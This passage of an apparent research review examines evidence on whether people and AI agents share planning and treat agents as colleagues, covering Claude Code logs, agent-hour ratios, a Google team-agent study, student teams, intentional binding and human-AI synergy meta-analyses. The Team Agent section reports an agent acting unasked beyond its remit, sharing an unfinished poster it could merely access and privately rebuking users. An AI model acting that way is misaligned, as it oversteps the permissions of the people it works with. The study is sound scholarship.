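| Cover the last three years | Planning | Treasurer |
| Leave out refunded donations | Planning | Claude |
| Call the page finished when its totals match the accounts | Planning | Treasurer |
| Write the page in JavaScript | Execution | Treasurer |
| Which file to change | Execution | Claude |
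| How to structure the code | Execution | Claude |
| How to store the monthly totals | Execution | Claude |
| Which tests to run | Execution | Claude |

The treasurer made three of the four planning decisions (75 percent) and one of the five execution decisions (20 percent). This is close to the averages in the study, where people made about 70 percent of planning decisions and 20 percent of execution decisions.

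Every decision counts equally in these shares. If refunds were a third of the money, leaving them out could matter more than the treasurer's three decisions combined. So a user could make most of the planning decisions without making the most important one.

A bigger problem for detecting co-agency is that the classifier has to credit each decision to one side. If Claude had asked "Should I leave out refunds?" and the treasurer had said yes, the idea would have been Claude's and the approval the treasurer's, but the classifier could credit only one of them. In the grant example from the opening section, the agent proposed a new funder and the ecologist agreed. A session full of such exchanges might look like one in which a person did nearly all the planning.

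The 70 percent average could also come from very different patterns. People might make about 70 percent of the planning decisions in every session, or they might make almost all of them in most sessions and leave them to Claude in the rest. Anthropic did find sessions in which Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. These can be at most about 37 percent of all sessions (0.30 divided by 0.80), because a larger share would raise Claude's average above the roughly 30 percent observed, even if Claude made no planning decisions in the other sessions. The real share could be much lower.

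Claude did the most work per prompt, about 16 actions, when it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. It took about 8 when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions. The average was around 10, and some prompts led to more than 100. Long runs therefore tended to occur when Claude had a say in the plan in these sessions, although a long run doesn't by itself show that an agent has one. An open-ended request such as "make this program easier to maintain" would explain both, since it leaves Claude more to decide and more to do.

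But Claude also took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and 5 for novices, probably because experts can specify a larger job at once. The number of actions alone can't show whether the user specified a large job or left Claude to work out what the job was.

Claude can make a large share of the planning decisions without being a co-agent, since the user may accept whatever it plans. Sessions in which the user and Claude share the planning and revise it several times would be better candidates for co-agency, but a typical session has only about four prompts, which leaves limited room for this.

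Anthropic also measured whether people accomplished what they had set out to do in a session, so this analysis left out the 7.7 percent of sessions with no clear goal. Some of those sessions may be the most relevant to co-agency, since a person without a clear goal could be forming one with Claude.

A language model made all these classifications by reading transcripts. Anthropic checked them against automatic records, such as whether a session had changed any code, and against the classifications of a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions. These checks are better than checking ten conversations, but two models can misjudge a decision in the same way. The study also covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

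### How long Claude runs and who stops it

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), timed each turn in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

The longest turns got longer, however. In Anthropic's data, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose gradually and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

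From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests the newcomers may have used it differently. People returning from the holidays may also have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Similar changes in who was using Claude Code, and for what, could have contributed to the earlier rise, so that rise isn't clear evidence that individual users were giving Claude more freedom.

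Supervision also varied with users' experience. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

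Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but there are other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions are probably unusual, and might have preferred automatic approval from the start. Turns without approval steps may also run longer, leaving more time for an interruption, so a higher interruption rate per turn doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely.

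Claude also stopped of its own accord. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A language model sorted the reasons on both sides, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
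| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To get test results or find out what was wrong | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
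| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 35 percent is probably the best sign of shared planning in any of these records, because choosing an approach is a planning decision. When Claude offers three approaches and the user picks one, the user is deciding among options Claude chose. If Claude leaves out the option of not doing the work, the user may never consider it. But most of these choices are probably about how to reach a goal the user already has, and the study doesn't separate out any that changed the goal.

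By contrast, only 5 percent of interruptions were to change the requirements. Users can also change them in their next prompt, so we can't tell from this figure how often their goals changed. We also can't tell whether Claude's work gave them the idea.

Anthropic is cautious about crediting Claude for stopping, because Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and some stops may come from product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before making changes. In those cases, the product's designers decided that Claude should consult the user.

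Anthropic also studied 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Some of the most autonomous agents ran routine checks on computer systems or watched an inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages. These agents can act without a new prompt each time, which gives them some initiative in the sense used here. But a person chose what they should watch for, so they don't set their own goals. Anthropic could see only individual actions, not the work they belonged to, so this part of the study can't show who planned it.

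### When agents work more hours than people

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees worked with interactively worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

The ratio depends on how the researchers counted. They included only sessions that employees started, and they added up the hours of all subagents, agents that take on parts of a job. They assumed that people work 40 hours a week, so the average employee had about 240 agent hours a week. A week has only 168 hours, so many agents must have been running at the same time. If one request sets off twenty subagents for an hour, it adds twenty agent hours, even if the person made every planning decision in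 advance. The ratio measures how much agents do, and it can rise without any change in who sets the goal.

The sixfold figure also leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, so it understates the total amount of agent work and excludes the agents most likely to start something unasked. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, reports that the two kinds of agent together had already passed employees' hours in March.

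Another of the study's figures, 80 percent, is almost certainly the share of session time that agents spend waiting for a person. For every minute an agent works in an interactive session, it waits about four minutes for a person. The Fortune article *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *The Agent Workforce Kit* (박정환 and Dominguez, 2026) both present the figure as a share of session time. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also takes from the study that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which follows only if the figure is a share of session time. The online description of the Fortune article instead presents it as the share of session delays caused by agents waiting for a person.

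This waiting shows that the sessions depend on people to continue, but it reveals little about what people contribute or how much they control. An agent can wait because its user is at lunch or busy with five other agents, and when the user returns, the answer may be a new plan or just "yes". The waiting may also affect the sixfold ratio. The count of agent hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, but if it includes shorter ones, agents spent some of the six hours waiting for a reply.

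Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. They estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results for several departments:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
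| Engineering and research | 424 |

The last figure comes to more than six million words a week for each person. Much of that is presumably code and intermediate work that nobody needs to read line by line. But someone or something has to choose what people read, and employees have started to give this job to agents too. Hochstein mentions one that sorts requests from other agents. An agent like this could influence a plan without making any planning decisions, because a problem it ranks low may never reach the person who would have changed the plan.

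The share of employees' interactive sessions that involved managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. The researchers call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents, reviewing their plans and writing instructions for them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but the figure comes from running a classifier on 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so it can't measure hours.

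Agents at Anthropic don't seem especially good at adjusting to people. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein argues that they can't judge when to interrupt because they have a poor model of what the engineer is doing. By Horvitz's account, they ignore how disruptive an interruption would be in the user's current situation. This is one engineer's impression, but another employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". If this problem is common, the agents' side of the mutual adjustment in co-agency is weak even at a company that has reorganised itself around agents.

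Other changes at Anthropic suggest that people still do most of the planning. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16 percent more. He thinks this suggests people are spending more time on coordination and decisions, but the company also tripled in size over the year, which would have led to more meetings anyway. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy, and the share of junior staff among new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. We'd expect this if agents were taking over execution, since junior engineers mostly carry out tasks that others have defined.

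Agents take part in some of this planning indirectly. Employees outside technical roles have personal agents that watch their email and calendars, write their to-do lists and brief them before meetings. If an agent puts one request at the top of the list and leaves another out, it can change what someone does that day. None of the published figures measures how often this happens.

According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing, partly because Anthropic was possibly about to go public. A company that sells agents benefits if they look productive, and outsiders can't reproduce the figures without the underlying data. This calls for more caution about the sixfold ratio than about the engineers' complaints, which are unlikely to help sell agents.

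### Reorganised jobs at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

Reorganising a job around AI can change a person's work a great deal without giving the AI any say in the change. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) describes one approach, which was to move people's jobs towards tasks that AI can't yet do. This resembles Licklider's half-automated systems. The AI's abilities determine which tasks are left for people, but managers decide to divide the work that way.

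The interviews also show why it matters which people do the planning. If a manager decides which tasks an agent handles, the planning is still human, but the employee who works with the agent may have little say in it. Cawley reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Such an employee could lose influence over their own work even if the agent gains none.

These accounts come from interviews a company held with its own customers, and they are not records of decisions. They are useful for learning what kinds of reorganisation exist, but they can't show how common each kind is across the economy.

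### Delegation, as far as the logs can show

The chats mostly fit the assistive role, and the coding sessions mostly fit delegation under human planning. Claude made a substantial share of the planning decisions, 30 percent, but there is no sign that this usually changes what people are trying to achieve. If people and agents were routinely changing each other's goals, we might expect people to interrupt more often to change requirements and to send more than four prompts per session.

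But these studies' samples make co-agency hard to find. The chats and coding sessions normally begin with a person's prompt, and the sixfold ratio counts only sessions that employees started. The finding that people started the work therefore mostly reflects how the samples were chosen rather than how people use AI. The samples would mostly exclude an agent that writes to its user first, such as one of OpenAI's Dots.

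Influence can also carry over from one session to another. Claude might remark on Monday that twelve rivers are too many for the budget, and on Thursday the ecologist might open a new session and ask for a plan covering six. A classifier given only Thursday's session would attribute the decision to the ecologist, who began it with a clear goal. Neither the coding study nor the chat study followed a project over time, so neither could detect this kind of influence.

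Results from other companies' products could differ in either direction. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asks for approval by default. An agent that guesses instead of asking would leave fewer questions in its logs and would probably make more of the planning decisions itself.

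## Do people come to treat an agent as a colleague?

Researchers and companies often call AI systems "teammates", but the word is weak evidence that anyone treats them as colleagues. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in their titles or keywords. In 18 of the 54 experiments in these papers, the AI only made a recommendation and a person made the final decision, a role Hughes and Habli call "assistant". In one experiment, people estimated the price of a house, saw the AI's estimate and then settled on a final estimate.

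The word fits other experiments better. In one, a person and an AI played the video game Rocket League, passing a ball back and forth with neither in charge. But Hughes and Habli point out that the usual definition, read strictly, would exclude this pair too, because it requires teammates to have unique and complementary abilities. It would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments. Two strikers who can do the same job are still teammates, so I think this counts more against the definition than against calling the pair teammates.

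The AI advised others in 32 experiments and managed others in 2, while people advised in 4 and managed in 20. Most of the goals were things like winning the game or classifying pictures correctly, which the researchers presumably chose in advance. The experiments can therefore show how people and AI systems divide a task, but usually not whether the AI influences what the task is. They also tend to be short, and people probably need more than one session to start treating anything as a colleague.

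### An agent in the team chat

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that had much more time. Over five months, more than 20 teams at Google used Team Agent, which had its own account and could join chats, documents and code repositories much as a new employee would. People could call on it by tagging it, but it could also act on its own reading of a conversation, which makes it a proactive agent. Its developers told it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate. They designed it to do the following without a request:

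- file bug reports based on discussions in the chat;
- schedule a meeting if the conversation seemed to call for one;
- turn a brainstorming session into a project document;
- point out when work departed from the team's earlier decisions;
- suggest that people move a discussion that was derailing the group chat.

In June and July 2026, researchers who hadn't worked on the agent interviewed 17 of its users from 11 teams. Some were very happy with it, and one called it a "lifesaver". It suggested a meeting when a group chat exchange had gone on too long, and it persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread. It also found a bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. Another user was glad when it messaged them privately to say that their work had drifted from the team's plan. The agent changed what that person was doing, but it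 did so to protect a goal the team had already set.

The agent's mistakes often came from not knowing things that its human colleagues took for granted:

| What the agent did | What it missed |
| --- | --- |
| Cited old or speculative notes as if they were settled | Files in a shared folder may be out of date |
| Filled a document with comments about contradictions | Different versions of a document are supposed to differ |
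| Tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs | Vice presidents don't usually fix bugs |
| Posted a link to an unfinished poster | Having access to a file isn't permission to share it |
| Offered to arrange a meeting during a lively debate | The people debating were happy to continue in the chat |

Some of these mistakes created work for other people. The comments about contradictions sent notifications to a group of developers, who lost part of a morning dealing with them. An unwanted offer of a meeting meant two colleagues had to awkwardly turn each other down. On Horvitz's account, the agent underestimated the harm of acting when nobody wanted it to.

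Another problem arose when someone asked for help in a group chat and the agent replied first. Colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the request and said nothing, but the agent wasn't helping. The user who described this called it a "bystander effect". It suggests that people can respond to an agent's message as they would to a colleague's, at least until they look more closely. But they may not have noticed who had replied, which would be a failure of the chat program's design more than a sign that they accepted the agent as a colleague.

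### A reproach, and what people made of it

The agent acted most like a colleague when it complained about being criticized in public. In a channel the whole team could read, an engineering lead had told it to "stop talking." The agent then messaged the lead privately to say that it appreciated the feedback but, as a team member, would have preferred to receive it in private. The lead was impressed and showed the group a screenshot. The user who told the interviewers this story concluded that the agent "has a feeling."

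The message shows that at least two people were willing to treat the agent's complaint as one a colleague might make. It is poor evidence that the agent felt anything, because the developers had given it the persona of a teammate and the job of coaching people on how they communicate. A polite note about giving feedback in private is roughly what we'd expect from those instructions. The message also doesn't establish that the agent had what Gilbert calls standing to rebuke anyone.

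Others reacted very differently to similar messages. One user was "freaked" when the agent privately objected to the tone of a teammate's sarcastic joke. Another began to feel they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as ones about hiring, to chats without the agent. Several of these users compared the agent to surveillance rather than to a difficult coworker, although people do sometimes avoid a colleague in this way.

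The 17 users didn't agree on what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and said it had a "soul", while a user outside that team said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Others compared it to a talkative intern, a failing apprentice or a puppy. Even people who compared it to a human worker weren't always as patient with it as they would be with one. One user observed that people take the time to explain things to a junior colleague who needs help, but are annoyed when an agent needs the same explanation, because they expect it to be useful already.

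How the agent was introduced also seemed to matter. Users who felt they had chosen to try it were fairly tolerant of its mistakes, but one who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked nearly everything it did unasked. Another user couldn't remember the team agreeing to private messages from it. Each team had a list of people the agent could start a conversation with, but such a list protects people only if the administrator who sets it up asks them before adding them.

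### Earning the right to act unasked

The user who felt that the agent had been imposed on the team also proposed a remedy, which Qadri and colleagues develop into a recommendation. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," the user said, adding that "earned agency" might be more acceptable. A new employee usually starts with easy tasks and gets harder ones after doing well. An agent could likewise begin by answering requests, and its team could let it act unasked only once it had proved reliable. One team already treated Team Agent this way, keeping it to low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where a mistake would do little harm.

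Giving an agent more freedom as it does good work is sensible, but it assumes that doing one task well predicts doing others well, which is a safer assumption for people than for agents. If a junior engineer fixes ten small bugs well, the team learns something about how they will handle the next one, and probably about their judgment in general. One user noted that Team Agent did some things very well and others very badly, in combinations rarely found in one person. An agent that is excellent at debugging may still tag the vice president when it shouldn't. A team would therefore have to let the agent earn permission separately for each kind of action, which takes more work than making a single decision about whether to trust it.

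Teams also need to know whether a correction has lasted. One user would tell the agent to respond less often, and it would agree, but the user couldn't see what had changed in its memory. If an agent's behaviour can change without its team knowing, its good record is weaker evidence of how it will behave in future.

Under this scheme, the agent would mostly earn initiative and autonomy rather than a say over what the team builds. Some users wanted to keep it that way. One insisted that humans should still dictate the direction, since the company pays them to make those decisions. Another user wanted the agent to challenge people as a good programme manager does, which is closer to co-agency.

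### Neither tool nor teammate

Qadri and colleagues argue that both of the usual words for such an agent are misleading. With a tool, a person starts the action, decides its purpose and limits, and answers for the result. Team Agent started actions itself, judged people's work and tried to influence their behaviour. It also had no single operator, and one user compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. If a company calls it a tool, managers may conclude that the organisation doesn't have to change.

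Qadri and colleagues argue against calling an agent a "teammate" because teams rely on human psychology. A colleague who breaks a promise may feel ashamed or damage their reputation, and colleagues trust each other partly because they expect some empathy and conscience. Teams have no such grounds for trusting an agent. Calling it a teammate can suggest that the usual social pressures will restrain it, and can make it unclear who answers for its mistakes. The researchers therefore want to treat agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", with separate permissions, a code of conduct and a clear chain of responsibility.

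The argument against "teammate" seems stronger to me. The argument for it relies on a description of a tool that actually describes the assistive role, and a thermostat, which is a tool, also starts actions without being asked. I still agree with its practical point that a company that gives an agent access to its shared documents should be able to see and undo what the agent did there, whatever it calls the agent.

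We can't tell from the interviews how common any of these reactions are, because the researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative attitudes. All 17 worked for one company that develops AI, 11 were software engineers, and 4 had used the agent for only a week. The evidence is also limited to what people remembered and chose to say. One user suspected that colleagues had been using the team chat less since the agent arrived. The company's chat logs could be used to check this, but the researchers didn't analyse them for changes in behaviour.

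### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured changes over time, though with students. Seventeen teams on an undergraduate course spent about ten minutes a week solving problems online with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. Software monitored the conversation and prompted Alex to speak when, for example, the team agreed too quickly or one member fell silent. The researchers randomly assigned nine teams a "Cognitive Agent", which questioned easy agreement and raised perspectives the team had missed. The other eight got a "Supportive Agent", which encouraged quiet members and acknowledged contributions that others had ignored, but wasn't allowed to propose solutions.

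The main analysis covers 48 students in the first, second, fourth and fifth sessions. It leaves out the third because of a technical problem. To check whether a difference between the agents could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the labels that recorded which team had which agent, and repeated this 10,000 times. The p-values below are the share of shuffles that produced a difference as large as the real one.

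| Measure | Teams with the Supportive Agent | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social words in replies to the agent | Used more from the first session | 0.095 |
| Ratings of how helpful the agent was | Rated it lower in every session | Below 0.001 |
| Ratings of how well the team worked together | Started lower and ended higher | 0.015 |
| Words like "teammate" in spoken reflections | Used more | 0.020 |

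Students seemed to adapt their language to the agent's role at once, but the first row shows that this could well be chance. The comparison with human teammates is clearer. Whichever version of the agent, Alex, they had, students expressed agreement much less often and used less social language when replying to it than when replying to each other, so on this measure they didn't talk to it as they did to a peer.

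Within each team, students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, while their trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. People who distrust AI may therefore change their minds about a particular agent fairly quickly. But the amount an agent writes is a crude measure of what it contributes, and the students may have been rewarding effort.

The teams' ratings of their own collaboration changed more slowly. Students rated whether they had combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent rated themselves lower than the others did at first, but higher by the last session analyzed. Positive emotional language in their spoken reflections followed a similar pattern. Based on the first session alone, the Cognitive Agent would have seemed better for the team.

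The obvious explanation is that the Supportive Agent gradually helped quieter students take part, but Nixon and colleagues also consider the possibility that students bonded over their shared annoyance with it. Some called the agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that found it least helpful improved the most. With 17 teams, there isn't enough data to tell which explanation is right. A comparison group with no agent would have helped, since student teams may get better at working together anyway.

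Students who had the less helpful agent also talked more about teammates. This might mean people can accept an agent socially while thinking little of its work, as they do with some human colleagues. But the researchers counted words, so "our teammate Alex was useless" would count as much as praise. And because the Supportive Agent's job was to draw attention to the other team members, it may have prompted students to think about teammates.

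Neither agent could have become a colleague in every sense. Alex came back each week in the same role but had no memory of individual students. It could take the initiative, but it worked on problems from the course, so the experiment can't show whether students would have let it change a goal.

### Measuring the feeling of control

How people describe an agent depends partly on the words they have. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem with an indirect measure of the sense of agency, which is the feeling that you control your actions and their effects. The measure relies on intentional binding, a small error in how people perceive time. When somebody chooses to press a button and a tone follows, the press seems to happen slightly later than it did and the tone slightly earlier.

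Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the press. If the press seems 20 milliseconds late and the tone 40 milliseconds early, the gap feels like 190 milliseconds, so the binding effect is 60 milliseconds. Experimenters compare this with cases where the person didn't act voluntarily or the press didn't cause the tone. They have usually interpreted a larger effect as a stronger sense of agency, although the person never has to answer a question about control.

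In 2011, Obhi and Hall used this measure on people acting in pairs. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* describes how either partner could press a key to cause a tone, and the other then pressed as soon as possible. People showed as much binding when they thought their partner had pressed first as when they thought they had done so themselves. Obhi and Hall then had people work with a hidden partner, either a human or a computer. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports that with the computer, binding disappeared even when people knew they had caused the tone. Working with a machine seemed to weaken people's sense of control over their own actions as well as the machine's.

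Later experiments mostly had similar results. Sahaï and colleagues (2019) used a joint version of the Simon task, in which the two partners respond to different signals. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, concluded from this research that replacing the human partner with a computer or robot consistently removed binding for both partners' contributions. They suggest that people's sense of their own agency in a joint action is linked to their sense of their partner's agency. In an experiment with physically connected controls, binding was weaker with a computer even though participants believed it was a person.

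A newer experiment by Woolford and Suzuki (2026), *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, complicates this. Two people used motorised arms to move a cursor on a screen. They guided the cursor to a button, pressed the button and estimated the delay between the press and a tone, which was 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. Each person did this alone, with a computer and with the other person. When the two people shared the cursor, it stayed at the midpoint between their hands, and each felt a pull towards the other's position.

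Binding didn't differ between the three conditions. But within human pairs, people who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed more binding, and this matched who tended to lead the movement and who tended to follow. There was no such relationship with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the movement, not whether they are working with a human. One weakness is that everyone did the conditions in the same order (alone, computer, human), although they went through the sequence twice to reduce the effect of practice.

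Researchers also dispute whether binding measures agency at all. Woolford and Suzuki describe an experiment in which people sat still and watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key, which was followed by a tone. They still perceived the gap between the two as shorter. Other work found that binding grows with how likely one event is to have caused the other. If binding mostly reflects how people judge causes, they might lose it with a computer only because they are less sure what caused the tone.

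Even if binding measures agency, it can't establish a shared feeling that "we" did something. Some psychologists use the term "we-agency" for a state in which partners' separate feelings of control merge into one. Le Besnerais and colleagues want to abandon the term, because binding for both partners' actions could equally mean that each person feels two separate agencies, their own and their partner's. A merger should reduce people's sense of their own control, but researchers who asked people directly during synchronised movement found no decrease.

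None of these experiments used anything like the agents in the Google study. Binding concerns effects that follow an action within a fraction of a second, whereas a report that an agent drafts overnight arrives hours after the request. The most relevant finding may be that leaders, who gave the orders in these experiments, showed binding for a follower's action but not for its result. If this carries over to delegation, people might feel that they set an agent to work without feeling that the finished draft is theirs. Le Besnerais and colleagues suggest studying people who edit text together online, which would be a good setting for testing this with an agent.

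### Calling an agent an employee

Companies can also encourage people to see an agent as a colleague by giving it a job title. Several articles in 2026 warned against this. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. According to a summary by the consulting firm BCG, managers found 18 percent fewer errors when the study presented the AI as an employee. The summary leaves out that only a minority of the managers showed this effect.

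The original study is *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which has a preliminary draft from March and a later version from July. The March draft begins with a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23 percent said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or work charts, and 31 percent said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, so these shares may not hold for companies in general.

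About a week later, 813 of the managers completed an experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about who had written them:

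- **AI tool:** the manager had used an AI tool to draft them.
- **AI employee:** "ALEX-3", an AI that reported to the manager and appeared on the organisational chart, had drafted them.
- **Human employee:** "Alex", a person in the same position, had drafted them.

The researchers measured accuracy with a score called F1, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly, the manager has caught 0.40 of the errors and 0.67 of the flags are right. F1 is twice the product of these two shares divided by their sum, which is 0.50 in this example.

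The table compares the "AI employee" label with the "AI tool" label, first for all managers and then for those whose companies already list agents on their organization charts.

| Outcome | All: AI tool | All: change with AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change with AI employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 accuracy | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
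| Asked for another review | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The label made little difference on average, but among managers whose companies had agents on their organization charts, accuracy fell by about 16 percent and managers shifted some responsibility from themselves to the AI. Wiles and colleagues think that the word "employee" matters only where the company has made it credible. In an interview with Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake.

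This is plausible, but the subgroup is small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers belonged to it, that is about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to companies with agents on their charts. These companies tend to be larger, and their managers less senior. The researchers tested firm size, daily AI use and working in the technology industry, and none produced the same pattern, but another difference between the companies might have produced it.

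The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the AI themselves and had only recently started. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had written the documents and had been on their team for six months. They may have checked less carefully because they assumed six months of work had proved ALEX-3 reliable, which is how "earned agency" is supposed to work.

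The rise in requests for another review is also less concerning because asking was usually the right decision for managers in this subgroup. Wiles told Dunham that managers were "kicking it down the road", but the experiment rewarded them for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. Managers in this subgroup caught well under half on average. The AI employee label made their decisions match their performance more often, by about 17 percentage points, so they may have known that they were checking less well.

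The human employee group is the most direct test of whether these managers treated the AI as a colleague. If they had, we'd expect ALEX-3 and Alex to affect them in similar ways. Instead, managers with agents on their charts were somewhat more accurate and asked for fewer reviews when they thought Alex had written the documents, though these estimates are too imprecise to show that the human label itself had any effect. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers put an AI employee in a category of its own, much as the Google researchers recommend. In this case, though, managers also checked the AI employee's work less carefully.

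## Does the pair do better than either alone, and what would that prove?

Some managers checked documents less carefully when they thought an "AI employee" had written them, so how people regard an agent can affect the quality of the work. Many experiments measure that quality by comparing what a person and an AI produce together with what one or both produce alone. The results help people decide whether to use AI for a task. Researchers sometimes also treat these results as evidence that the AI is a real teammate, but that is much harder to show with this kind of comparison.

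### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 out of 100 questions right, an AI gets 80, and the two together get 76. There are two ways to score the pair:

- **Augmentation** is the pair's score minus the person's score alone: 76 − 70 = 6.
- **Synergy** is the pair's score minus the better of the two scores alone: 76 − 80 = −4.

A person can do better with an AI's help than alone, but worse than the AI would have done by itself. The first comparison measures augmentation, and the second measures synergy, which is negative here. If the law requires a doctor to make a diagnosis, augmentation is the more useful figure, because using the AI alone isn't an option. Negative synergy is a reason to let the AI work alone on jobs it could do without a person.

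Augmentation and synergy can move in opposite directions as AI improves. If a new model scores 95 alone and the pair now scores 88, augmentation rises from 6 to 18 while synergy falls from −4 to −7.

Experiments score performance on different scales, so researchers doing a meta-analysis convert each difference into a common unit, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is roughly the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the first pair above would have an augmentation of 0.5 and a synergy of −0.33.

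### Pairs usually fall short of the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, and the two papers share almost no studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
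| --- | --- | --- |
| Average augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Average synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone. The synergy figure for generative AI is the less certain of the two new figures, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

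The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text. The creation figure could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably wasn't. Synergy varied even more with who was better alone, averaging 0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was.

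Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single research project, in which people saw the AI's prediction before they answered:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

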